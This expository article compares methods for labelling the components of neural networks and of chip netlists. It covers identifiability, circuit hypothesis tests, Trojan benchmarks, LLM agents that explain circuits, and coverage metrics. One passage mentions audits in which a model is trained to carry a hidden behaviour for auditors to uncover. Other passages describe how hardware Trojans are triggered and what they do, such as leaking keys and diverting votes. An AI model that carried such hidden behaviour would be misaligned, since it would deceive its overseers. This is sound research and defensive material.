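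Wu and colleagues concluded that both groups had each made a correct observation. In the networks they examined, each neuron's weights came from a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had said, and were also nearly constant on cosets. But neither group had worked out how the neurons work together. In the new account, the matrices shuffle a small set of vectors, much as the rearrangements shuffle the five objects. Each vector stays in place under some of the rearrangements, which produces the cosets.

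The new account also explains why networks learn one representation much more often than another with matrices of the same size, a difference that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for the common representation and ten for the rare one. A complete mechanism needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so it needs at least 25 neurons for the common representation and 100 for the rare one.

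The dispute is only partly settled, because Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained. Their compact proofs gave good guarantees for roughly the same share.

### Thousands of explanations that pass

Two research groups usually propose only a few explanations between them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search systematically for candidate explanations. They call a method "identifiable", a term borrowed from statistics, if its criteria leave only one valid explanation.

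Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tested every possible subnetwork and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each one as a circuit of logic gates and found an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per subnetwork, or about 45,500 in total.

An invented neuron shows how one subnetwork can have so many. Suppose its activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when exactly one is 1, and 1 when both are. If everything above 0.25 counts as 1, the neuron is an OR gate. If only values above 0.75 count, it is an AND gate. Each choice is valid as long as the later neurons can also be read as gates that use its result, and several neurons with two or three readings each quickly produce hundreds of combinations. (An analyst with a netlist doesn't have this freedom, because the gate library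 fixes what counts as 0 and 1.)

Méloux and colleagues also started from two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and searched for neurons that carried the intermediate results, using the interchange interventions described earlier. They found 159 mappings with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm. These mappings only divided the activity of a few neurons into 0s and 1s, unlike the unrestricted alignments that can make any algorithm fit.

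As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of gate interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one gate interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping. The numbers fell when networks had to compute several functions at once, at least for up to four functions, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

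In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 subnetworks that reproduced those layers' output. Nobody could list all the explanations of a language model, so we don't know whether the problem is as bad there. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

These totals count the same algorithm again each time it appears in different neurons, and some of the 85 subnetworks may differ only in neurons that add little. But the totals also leave out interpretations in which several neurons together carry one gate's value, so the true number is higher in that respect.

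Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is enough reason to reject an explanation in favor of a completely different one. They suggest stricter rules, such as requiring a causal reason for leaving out any component and testing each explanation in several ways.

### Comparing a neural circuit with random ones

A neural circuit may also score only slightly better than random sets of components of the same size. For example, a proposed circuit might recover 80% of a model's performance when random sets recover 75%.

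Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published neural circuits. Two came from transformers that software had built from written programs. The other four came from trained transformers:

- The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence.
- The name circuit finishes sentences such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to".
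- The year circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.
- The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

Three strict tests check for the properties of an ideal neural circuit. The equivalence test requires the circuit and the full model to be about equally likely to do better than the other on a random example. The independence test ablates the circuit and requires the remaining model's scores to be unrelated to the full model's. The minimality test requires that removing any connection from the circuit matter more than removing most connections that the researchers added at random.

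| Neural circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both built from programs | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Docstring | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Names | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Years | Failed | Failed | Failed |

A pass means only that the test found no departure from the ideal, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the first two tests miss a departure. The failures are more informative. About half of the connections in the year circuit, and a fifth of those in the name circuit, could be removed with little effect on how well the circuit matched the model.

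The neural circuits did better when compared with 100 random circuits. The name and year circuits matched the full model clearly better than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits that contained 30%. These neural circuits contain unnecessary parts and leave out useful ones, but their scores are far better than chance would produce.

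Researchers can also use a whole network with random weights as a control. In the experiments described earlier, flexible alignments fitted untrained language models perfectly. When this happens, a perfect score on the trained model gives no evidence of what training produced.

The same control makes sense for sparse autoencoders. A researcher can train one autoencoder on a trained transformer and another on a transformer with random weights, then label and score both sets of features the same way. A random transformer's activity still depends on the text it receives, so an autoencoder might find a feature that is active on the word "Wednesday". That label would be true, but it would only describe something already in the text. The trained transformer's score is therefore evidence of learned structure only to the extent that it exceeds the random transformer's score. A modest difference wouldn't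 make the trained model's labels false, but researchers would need other evidence, such as interventions, that the model uses those features.

### Labels that fit one dataset

A label may also describe the test data more than the component. Suppose a neuron is active on the word "court". If a researcher looks only at sports news, the examples that activate it most may all be about tennis, and "tennis" will seem a good label. In legal documents, the same neuron will seem to detect trials. Each label could do well on held-out text from its own dataset, so the usual test wouldn't reveal the mistake, but comparing the strongest examples from both datasets would.

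The choice of data can affect interventions too. Shi and colleagues ablated components by replacing their activity with that from an altered sentence, such as one with the year 1901 instead of 1973. Ablating the year or name circuit this way did more damage than ablating the entire model. That result is hard to explain by where the model does its work, and it disappeared when the researchers set the activity to zero instead. They conclude that damage from ablation isn't enough to judge a neural circuit, because the measure can pick up peculiarities of the dataset, especially with altered sentences.

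A researcher with only one dataset can still report an accurate label by naming the dataset in it, as in "active on tennis reports in this collection of sports news". This is less impressive than "tennis neuron", but it doesn't extend to text the researcher hasn't tested, such as legal documents.

### When several labels are true

Some philosophers of science would object to the search for a single correct label. They argue that the world is too complicated for one explanation to cover everything, and that several explanations can be true together if they answer different questions or leave out different details. For example, an analyst can show that the two labels for the memory made partly of multiplexers are compatible by listing the memory's parts and finding the multiplexers among them. Wu and colleagues similarly derived both the matrices and the cosets from one account.

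Méloux and colleagues accept this view of explanation, but they designed their study so that it wouldn't apply. All their candidates explain the same behaviour of the same network at the same level of detail. For instance, XOR can be built in these two ways:

- (a or b) and not (a and b)
- (a and not b) or (b and not a)

Both versions correctly describe XOR as a whole, but when a and b are both 1, the two intermediate results are both 1 in the first version and both 0 in the second. If one researcher says a neuron carries "a or b" and another says it carries "a and not b", they disagree about that neuron, and they can't resolve the disagreement by saying they are describing it at different levels.

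A more pragmatic reply is that an explanation only needs to predict what the network does or help people control it. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, noting that classical mechanics has two formulations that describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Researchers who take this position have to say what they want the explanation for. Either description of XOR is enough to predict the network's answers, but a researcher who plans to change the neuron needs to know whether the two descriptions predict different results and, if so, which prediction is right.

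## Testing the methods on systems whose design is known

An equivalence check can determine whether a group of gates is a counter, but not how many counters a search missed. Suppose a chip contains 50 counters and a method reports 40, of which 36 are real. A solver can expose the four false labels, but only someone with the original design knows that the method missed 14 counters. Researchers therefore judge a whole method by testing it on systems whose design they already know.

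### Hiding a known design

Hardware researchers can fairly easily test a labeling method on a circuit whose design they know. For example, they take the source code of a processor, synthesize it, flatten it and remove the names, while keeping a private record of which gates came from which module. They give the method only the flat netlist and compare its labels with the record. They can repeat the test with other synthesis settings to see whether the method depends on one style of wiring.

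In 1999, Hansen and colleagues reconstructed the high-level designs of the ISCAS-85 circuits, which were available only as gate-level netlists. It was one of the first systematic studies of netlist reverse engineering. For each circuit, they published annotated diagrams and a model that software can simulate. The model divides the gates into standard blocks, each labeled with its function. Other researchers have used these models to study test generation and timing.

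Scoring a labelling method against these models means comparing it with an earlier piece of reverse engineering. This does little harm when judging behaviour, because a solver can check that a block computes the same thing as its gates, but no solver can determine whether the original designers intended the same blocks.

The circuits are also unusually easy to reverse engineer. Azriel and colleagues describe the 1999 techniques as intuitive, at least partly manual, and good enough for small, custom-built circuits. Looking for modules from manufacturers' databooks worked because engineers in 1985 built circuits out of those modules, but it doesn't work on a modern chip, whose gates come from synthesis software.

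### Planting changes for someone else to find

Researchers who test a method on a design they know may unknowingly adjust the method until it finds what they know is there. A blind test prevents this. For *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues split into a red team and a blue team. The red team planted ten changes in each of four chips as stand-ins for hardware Trojans, and the blue team tried to find them without knowing what or where they were.

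Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the red team altered the design files because the factory had already made the chips. The blue team photographed the chips with an electron microscope and used software to compare every cell (a gate or similar small element) with the one at the same position in the design file. In each chip, four of the changes appeared as logic cells where the file showed only filler, and six appeared as cells of a different type from the one in the file. The columns below give the manufacturing generation in nanometres, from oldest to newest.

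| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. It also raised 517 false alarms, so only about one in 15 of the cells it flagged had changed. The three missed changes are more worrying than the false alarms, which are acceptable here because a person can look through a few hundred pictures and because dust or debris explained 161 of the errors.

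Ten changes per chip are too few for a precise estimate of how often the method fails. A method that misses a third of all replaced cells would still find six out of six about 9% of the time. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues re-analysed the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) and concluded that a few randomly chosen changes may also not have covered the hardest cases.

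This experiment tested the names of single cells, but the arrangement would suit any labelling method. The neural counterpart is an audit, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another group tries to discover it. The red team in the chip experiment knew exactly which cells it had changed, whereas people who train a behaviour into a model don't know which components produce it. They can judge whether the auditors found the behaviour, but they can't check the auditors' labels against a known answer.

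### Faults in the benchmarks

A known design is useful only if it does what its documentation claims. For more than a decade, researchers have tested methods for detecting hardware Trojans on Trust-Hub, a public collection of designs with inserted Trojans. Krieg examined 83 of Trust-Hub's 106 designs in *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB* (2023) and judged only three to be effective hardware Trojans.

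Krieg asked four yes-or-no questions about each design, and an effective Trojan had to pass on all four:

- Correctness: do the original design and the Trojan behave as specified?
- Maliciousness: can an attacker use the Trojan to do harm?
- Stealthiness: does it stay hidden while engineers build and test the design?
- Persistence: is it still there after synthesis?

One of the designs, AES-T800, is an encryption unit containing a Trojan that should leak the secret key after four particular inputs in a row. When Krieg simulated the source code, the Trojan activated only after those inputs. After synthesis, its trigger switched on as soon as the circuit came out of reset, whatever the inputs were. The way the code was written caused the synthesis software to use latches, storage elements that respond to the level of a signal rather than the rise of the clock. The Trojan also needed an output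 that the original design lacked. If an engineer left that output unconnected, the software might delete the whole Trojan as unused logic.

On these designs, a detection method could get credit for finding a Trojan that is no longer hidden, or lose points for missing one that no longer exists. In some of the other designs, automatic tools inserted triggers in rarely active parts of the circuit. Krieg used a SAT solver to look for inputs that would activate such triggers and in almost all cases found none.

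However, the figure of three in 83 comes from a strict standard. Extra files and inconsistent indentation count against stealthiness, although neither appears in a netlist. At least 30 of the designs failed only on correctness. In some of these, the Trojan worked as intended and the fault was in the original design, a serial port that could not send data. Researchers could probably still use them to test whether a method detects suspicious logic. It is harder to excuse that, according to Krieg, nobody had publicly documented these limitations in the years that people had been reporting results on the collection.

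### Results that others cannot repeat

Karadağ and colleagues surveyed 187 papers in their field and tried to reproduce the results. Of these papers, 31 came with public code or data, and they could reproduce the key results of seven.

The investigators measured how much of the published evidence an outsider can check, which is very little. They didn't show that the other 180 papers are unreliable. Only 18 papers had available materials, testable results and tools that ran, so a success rate of seven out of 18 is fairer. The failures came mainly from missing netlists, images, labelled data or scoring programs. All 20 available tools ran, though 14 needed repair first. The investigators spent at least six hours on each set of materials before giving up, and they didn't contact the creators. Papers with defence or industry connections shared their materials least often.

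A reproducible result may still come from a test that was too easy. Besides assuming error-free netlists, some methods for identifying modules assume that an earlier step has already separated the modules perfectly. Others assume that the analyst knows which wire of the unknown module corresponds to which wire of the reference. Both are hard problems, so a method that scores well under these assumptions may score lower when the steps run in sequence. As an invented example, suppose a method labels 95% of modules correctly when it has the right boundary and wire order, and each of those earlier steps succeeds 80% of the time. If the failures are independent, only about 61% of modules will get through all three steps.

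Karadağ and colleagues recommend shared benchmarks with realistic errors and several levels of optimisation, which somebody would have to maintain as chips change. They also want researchers to publish their scoring programs. Dorschel and colleagues could question the original conclusions from the red team's experiment only because Puschner and colleagues had released the images, the altered design files and the software.

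### A processor studied like a brain

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) reports the best-known test of this kind, which applied neuroscientists' methods of analysis to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Neuroscientists usually can't look up what a part of the brain does, so they have no direct way to tell whether these methods give correct answers.

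The Visual6502 group had photographed the chip through a microscope and recovered a netlist of 3,510 transistors, the switches that make up gates. The netlist was accurate enough to run old video games in simulation, so Jonas and Kording could record the state of every transistor and remove any of them, which nobody can do with the neurons of a large brain. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

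They began with lesions, the equivalent of studying patients with damage to one part of the brain. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game. By the usual reasoning, these would be "Donkey Kong transistors" or "Space Invaders transistors".

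Those labels are wrong, because no transistor in the chip is specialised for a game. The transistors belong to simple units such as adders, which the games use in different ways. Suppose that only Donkey Kong subtracts during startup. Removing a transistor that the chip needs only for subtraction would then stop Donkey Kong from starting, but not the other two games. Donkey Kong does need this transistor, but the label would fail on any new game that also subtracts during startup.

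Jonas and Kording also looked for tuning, a relation between a neuron's activity and some property of the outside world. They compared how often each transistor switched on with the brightness of the pixel the game had just drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to particular brightness levels. The five transistors they show are not directly related to pixel brightness, though many researchers would take the same result in a brain as a sign that the cells help to represent brightness. Jonas and Kording think the tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game. For instance, a transistor that is busy during a dark loading screen would appear to be tuned to dark pixels.

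The other analyses gave a mixture of false findings and true ones that explained little.

| Analysis | What it seemed to show | What is known about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several types of transistor | There is one physical type, used in different ways |
| Averaging activity over a region | Regional rhythms much like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
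| Testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Registers influence the accumulator (the main working register), but in Pitfall the accumulator does not influence the registers | The first finding is right and the second is wrong |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Some patterns follow the clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory | Both signals are real, but finding them reveals little about how the chip processes information |

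None of this came close to what a student of electrical engineering learns about a processor: that it fetches an instruction, decodes it, and uses the result to control registers and an arithmetic unit. Yet the netlist contained enough information for a much better account. Subramanyan and colleagues' software found the arithmetic unit in the netlist of a comparable processor, the 8051. That suggests the fault was in the methods and not in the amount of data. (The comparison is an inference, and an analyst of the 6502 would first have to group its transistors into gates.)

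Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain, which is more complicated than a processor. They accept that the differences between the two call for caution, since neurons are noisy and analog, have far more inputs than transistors, and evolved rather than being designed.

A more specific objection is that booting a video game uses much of the processor at once, so no lesion could have isolated a function. Jonas and Kording largely concede this. They write that the lesions could have been more meaningful if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. But neuroscientists also find it very hard to design a task that requires only one kind of computation. The paper describes its subject as the "naïve use" of these methods, so it is weaker evidence against carefully designed experiments. Jonas and Kording also judge the results against a textbook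 description of the processor rather than scoring the methods numerically, and someone who wanted less than a full explanation might judge the results more favorably.

Interpretability researchers have some advantages here, since they can give a network thousands of prompts that differ in a single word and can replace a component's activity instead of deleting it. But a label based on the texts that most activate a neuron rests on much the same evidence as a tuning curve, and setting a component to zero is a lesion. Someone who relies on either method alone could easily mislabel a component, as in the example of the Donkey Kong transistor.

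### Neural networks built from known programs

To run such a test on a neural network, researchers need one whose mechanism they know. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to get one. The first is Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023. It translates programs in a small language called RASP into transformer weights, much as synthesis software translates Verilog into gates.

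One of the programs that Khan and colleagues use computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input c, x, a, the right output is 0, 1/2, 1/3. The first layer's neurons mark every "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. An attention head in the next layer averages the marks up to the current position, which gives 0, then (0 + 1)/2, then (0 + 1 + 0)/3. Because somebody wrote the program first, the labels "marks every x" and "averages the marks" are part of the design.

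Compiled networks have weights unlike those that training produces, so a method could work on them for reasons that don't apply to trained networks. InterpBench, by Gupta and colleagues, makes the test more realistic by training new transformers to imitate the compiled ones. The training uses interchange interventions, which replace a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. After each swap, the new network's answer should change just as the program's would. The training also penalises any contribution from components outside the intended neural circuit. The finished models, which Khan and colleagues call semi-synthetic, have weights and activity close to those of ordinary trained transformers, but researchers still know what each component does.

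This ground truth is less independent than a chip's. A designer's record of which gates belong to an adder doesn't depend on how anyone later tests the netlist. In InterpBench, a component has its label because training made it respond correctly to swaps, and many interpretability methods use the same kind of swap as their main test. Those methods may therefore do better on InterpBench than on networks that nobody trained to suit them. (This is an inference.)

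Mueller and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, MIB, also compares methods for finding neural circuits. According to Khan and colleagues, its two scores for this task derive from faithfulness. A high score therefore shows that a method finds enough of the right components, but a method could rank first without producing any functional labels for them.

### When language models write the labels

Khan and colleagues built a benchmark to test the labels themselves. They traced each of 163 components in 84 InterpBench models back to the program variable it implements and wrote a short description of what the component does. They also gave each component one of five tags, such as "indicator" for the neurons that mark every "x" and "aggregator" for the head that averages the marks.

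They then tested agents, which are language models that can write and run code. An agent receives the neural circuit and some examples of the network's inputs and outputs. For each component, it makes observations, proposes a label, designs an intervention to test the label, and decides whether the result supports it. If not, it proposes another, up to a limit of three. If none is supported, the agent keeps the last one as a tentative explanation.

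Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the descriptions as wrong (0), partly right (0.5) or right (1), and the lower of the two grades counted. The models also judged whether the agent had worked out the whole network's task.

| Model behind the agent | Correct tags | Average description grade | Correct task | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
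| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The tag scores look better than they are. The benchmark has 43 attention heads and exactly 43 components tagged "aggregator" or "router", so it seems that heads always have one of those two tags and blocks of neurons have one of the other three. If so, an agent that tagged every head "aggregator" and every block of neurons "mapper", the most common tag, would be right 64% of the time without examining anything. The weakest model scores barely above that, and the best scores 15 points above it.

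The description grades are more informative, but they rest on several assumptions, including that the judges are reliable. Khan and colleagues checked this by having two people grade the output of all four agents on 17 components. The people agreed closely with each other and fairly closely with the language models. Taking the lower grade also limits the benefit a model might get from judging its own work.

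A second assumption is that the program variable correctly describes the trained component. But swaps, like causal scrubbing, can't distinguish neurons that mark every "x" from neurons that mark everything except "x". If an agent gave the second description, a judge using the first as the reference answer might mark it wrong.

The grades also don't depend on how the agent arrived at its answer. A person who sees that c, x, a gives 0, 1/2, 1/3 may guess the task without looking at the network. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without imposing their procedure. It identified the whole task as often as their own agent did with the same model, but it intervened causally in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. Its descriptions of the individual components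 were worse, so the procedure did help there.

When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage from their agent, the average description grade fell by only 0.07 for Claude, 0.06 for Gemini and 0.01 for the other two models. They insist that a label needs a causal test even if the first guess is right. That is sound advice, but their main scores don't measure the testing they value most. A chip analyst would have the same problem with a program that named modules correctly but never ran the equivalence check.

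Human raters scored the agents' plans from 0 to 2 on whether each experiment could support or refute the label. GPT-5.4 had the best plans, at 1.71, but about half of its attempts to run code failed. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its plans scored only 1.24. One agent claimed that a component detected spam by combining information from earlier words, then designed a test that ignored the part about earlier words. Stronger models have come out since and would probably make fewer programming errors, but it is less certain that they would design better tests.

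### From built models to trained ones

Khan and colleagues also tested their agents on a network that had not been built for the purpose. They used Llama 3 8B, in which earlier research had identified a circuit for adding three numbers. They selected ten components and used interventions to work out what each one does. Some turned out to be redundant, and a good description had to include this. Three people then graded the agents' descriptions.

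| Model behind the agent | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had the best description grade on the built models, marginally ahead of Claude, but by far the worst on Llama. It often relied on the logit lens, a technique that reads a component's activity as though it were the network's final output. Several components that seemed to compute the sum, because their activity already pointed to the right one, made little difference to the answer when researchers intervened on them. Labelling a transistor by the brightness of a pixel is much the same mistake, since in both cases the activity correlates with the result without producing it.

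Ten components in one neural circuit are too few to rank the models reliably, and the reference labels here are the researchers' own interpretation. Still, a difference of eight to one is hard to attribute to chance, and it is a clear reason not to choose a method by its score on built models alone.

There are good reasons to expect such a gap. The built neural circuits have fewer than two components on average, and their training discourages anything outside the intended circuit from contributing. A method tested on them rarely has to handle backup heads or components with several functions, but in Llama it has to handle redundant routes. Shi and colleagues' strict tests also suggest a gap, since only the neural circuits that software had built from programs passed all three. Trained networks may be less tidy, or the published accounts of them may be incomplete, and the tests don't distinguish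 between these explanations.

A method's failure on a built model is more useful to know about than its success. If it can't find the component that marks every "x" in a two-layer network, we have little reason to trust its labels in a network with thousands of components. Success shows that the method can work when each component has one function and its boundary is already defined. Hardware researchers have the same problem when they move from small, unoptimised netlists to real chips. They can narrow the gap by synthesising larger designs with heavier optimisation, because they still have the source code however complicated the netlist becomes. Interpretability researchers could likewise build networks with deliberate backups and shared components, but they would still have to guess which complications matter most in a trained network, because nobody has the source code for one.

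## From labelled parts to an account of the whole

An analyst could prove every label in a netlist correct and still not know what the chip is for. The netlist records exactly how the labelled parts connect, but control logic, the hardest part to label, determines when each one is active. The netlist also may not show what the signals represent in the outside world.

Correct labels make the rest of a system easier to understand. In a router that Subramanyan and colleagues analysed, two of the counters turned out to hold the positions of the first and last entries in a queue. Knowing that these parts were counters helped explain the surrounding logic, which the software had not labelled. But some parts usually remain unlabelled, so researchers report their progress as coverage, the share of the system that has a label, correct or not.

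### What coverage counts

Subramanyan and colleagues count a gate as covered if it belongs to any module their software has inferred. Coverage in eight test designs ranged from 45% to 93%, with the highest in a 16-bit processor. The three largest designs were above 70%. The smaller designs did worse because irregular control logic made up more of their gates. The software searches only for datapath modules, so it could not have reached 100% on any design.

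The reported coverage for the large chip, which was divided into seven cores, was 68%. This is a percentage of the 168,730 elements left after buffers and similar elements were removed from the original 375,090. Other counting rules give very different figures for the same result (the last two are calculated from the published numbers).

| Counting rule | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Labelled elements as a share of the simplified netlist | 68% |
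| Labelled elements as a share of the original netlist | About 31% |
| The same, but counting the removed elements as understood | About 86% |

The published choice is reasonable, since a buffer needs little explanation, but readers must know the rule to compare 68% with the figure for another chip. About seven of the 68 percentage points also seem to come from a single structure of more than 12,000 gates that reads out a video image. The researchers found it with an algorithm they wrote for this chip, knowing that the chip contained a video controller.

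Coverage also depends on the kind of chip. *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (Klix, Albartus and colleagues, 2024) tested software that looks for arithmetic in FPGA netlists. The software starts from carry chains, the rows of linked elements that FPGAs use for addition, and it confirmed a function for 94% of them under at least one control setting. But the confirmed operations contained from 1% to 91% of a design's combinational gates. The 1% was for a processor, which has few carry chains, so the low figure could be mistaken for a failure of the software. The 91% was for a signal filter that does little except arithmetic.

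Scoring by gate count also favors methods that find only regular datapath logic, although the small control part may hold more of the information. Azriel and colleagues suggest counting statements in a specification instead. "The processor has a 32-bit arithmetic unit" would be one statement, however many gates the unit has, while a complicated communication protocol might take hundreds of lines.

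Suppose a chip has 9,000 datapath gates that 20 sentences can describe, and 1,000 control gates that need 200 sentences. A method that labels only the datapath covers 90% of the gates but 9% of the description. Counting sentences is rather arbitrary, because people would split the same description into different numbers of sentences. Azriel and colleagues say that measuring the information recovered is still an open problem.

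They also repeat a complaint by Meade and colleagues that some coverage figures count every gate an algorithm has put into a group, correctly or not. By that standard, a program that labelled every gate as part of an adder would have perfect coverage.

### Two Trojans made of ordinary parts

The Trojans that Subramanyan and colleagues planted in a voting machine and an 8051 processor consist of ordinary parts. One diverts votes after a secret key sequence, and the other zeroes the arithmetic unit's results after repeated XOR instructions. The software found and labelled most of the parts of both.

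| Design | Label | What the part does in the Trojan |
|---|---|---|
| Voting machine | Decoders and demultiplexers | Help recognise the secret key sequence |
| Voting machine | Register | Supplies the value that replaces the vote |
| Voting machine | Multiplexer | Chooses between the voter's button and the register |
| 8051 | Counter | Counts consecutive XOR instructions |
| 8051 | Decoders | Detect when the count reaches its target |
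| 8051 | Gating function | Sets the arithmetic unit's output to zero |

All of these labels are correct, but many harmless chips contain the same kinds of parts, so an analyst has to work out what the parts do together. In the 8051, the analyst would first find the accumulator, the register that receives the results of the adder and subtractor, and then a group of gates that can force those results to zero. The analyst would trace the signal that switches these gates on back through the decoders to the counter. What the counter counts hardly matters by then, because there is no good reason for a processor to zero all its results permanently when a count reaches some value.

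In the voting machine, the main clue is the multiplexer that replaces the vote. The labels help the analyst find the right part of the circuit, but the software doesn't label control logic, so the gates that decide when to replace the vote lack a complete label. The analyst has to study their state machine by hand.

Subramanyan and colleagues conclude that an analyst can find a Trojan without labelling the whole chip. They even consider it an advantage that the labels describe small components, because attackers can design Trojans in many ways but will probably build them from counters, decoders and multiplexers. This is plausible, but they didn't test it on an analyst. They knew what they had planted, and they could compare each altered design's modules with those in the clean version, which a real analyst wouldn't have. The voting machine also contained few multiplexers, so an extra one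 stood out much more than it would among tens of thousands of modules.

Finding one Trojan is also easier than showing that a chip has none. If labels cover 93% of a 10,000-gate chip, 700 gates are unlabelled, which is more than enough for a small Trojan. As the two examples show, a Trojan could also be made of gates that already have correct labels.

Overlap removal can make the search even harder, because it may drop the label of a small part such as the voting machine's extra multiplexer. Because the part is small, coverage hardly changes, and the analyst gets no warning that an important label is missing.

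### Checking an account by running it

The iPhone 7 contains a small FPGA that Apple calls Maggie in its firmware. Klix and colleagues recovered the netlist and tried to explain the whole design without access to the original. They assigned 4,570 of the netlist's 5,496 gates, or 83%, to some structure.

| Structure | Gates | Grouped by |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | 1,342 | Software |
| Multiplexers | 1,217 | Software |
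| Arithmetic units | 692 | Software |
| Other datapath modules | 688 | Hand |
| Control logic | 631 | Hand |
| Unassigned | 926 | |

The 83% measures how many gates the researchers sorted, which is more than they understood. The 631 control gates count as assigned, although the researchers never separated the state machines those gates belong to. The number of register gates, 1,342, equals the number of flip-flops in the netlist, so the software apparently put every flip-flop into some register. It could have done that even if all the groups were wrong, and the researchers couldn't score the groups without the original design.

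The control logic was the main obstacle. The usual search for feedback loops didn't help, because a single group of interconnected loops contained most of the netlist. Klix and colleagues therefore observed what the control logic did in use instead of trying to work out everything it could do. They put an adapter board between the FPGA and the phone's circuit board, recorded the signals going in and out, and fed the recorded inputs into a simulation of the netlist. The simulation included the unassigned gates, since an analyst can simulate a gate without knowing its purpose. It showed the value of every internal wire at every moment.

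Comparing the simulated outputs with the recorded ones also tested the netlist. This test was necessary because the researchers had manually repaired 36 wires that initially lacked a source or a destination.

The simulation showed that four multiply-and-add units did nearly all the calculation, each repeating a sequence of steps. For every step, the researchers traced each number back to its source. At a multiplexer, they looked up which input it was passing on at the time. At a register, they went back to when it had last received a new value. They turned the resulting equations into a Python program and checked its outputs against those recorded from the phone.

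A signal-processing expert read the program and explained what it was for. The FPGA controls the motor that makes the phone's solid home button feel as if it clicks. It compares the motor's movement with the intended movement and corrects the signal driving the motor. The expert needed only the program and no knowledge of netlists.

Running the program tests whether the labels work in combination, which coverage doesn't measure. If the researchers had reversed the bits of one register or traced one number to the wrong source, the outputs would probably have been wrong. The missing 17% of gates did not prevent the program from working. But the check covers only what the phone did during the recordings. If the control logic has a mode that the phone never entered, the program may leave it out and still pass. (This limitation is an inference.) Such an omission would matter little to someone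 who wants to know how the button's click works, but it would worry someone looking for a Trojan.

Much depended on human judgement. People grouped 1,319 gates, decided which flip-flops belonged to the control logic, traced the numbers through the simulation and interpreted the result. The work took months, partly because the researchers had to write their own tools. Each stage relied on earlier findings that they often couldn't verify, and they compare parts of the work to "groping in the dark". Proofs for the arithmetic units gave them some results they could rely on, but they couldn't check the whole until they could compare outputs.

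Klix and colleagues later automated much of the process and tried it on a signal filter whose design they knew. The software assigned over 95% of its roughly 1,000 gates, grouped the registers exactly as in the original and put the bits of every word in the right order. An expert who hadn't been told what the design was drew a diagram that largely matched the official one. Klix and colleagues take this as support for their account of the phone. It supports the general approach, but the filter is about a fifth of the size and its relevant control signals were easy to find, so it is a weaker test of the part that caused the most trouble in the phone.

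*CRESS* calls functional identification complete only when it produces a perfect reconstruction that allows formal verification, and partial otherwise. By that standard, the phone study's identification was partial, although the study achieved its purpose.

### What is left over in a neural network

Interpretability researchers often measure the share of an effect they can explain instead of counting components. For example, McDougall and colleagues estimated in 2023 that making repeated words less likely explained 76.9% of the effect of the copy-suppression head described earlier, which is in GPT-2 small. That was an unusually complete description of a component at the time, but it covered only one of the model's 144 heads. The figure also doesn't show whether the other 23% is a second function or a less tidy version of the first.

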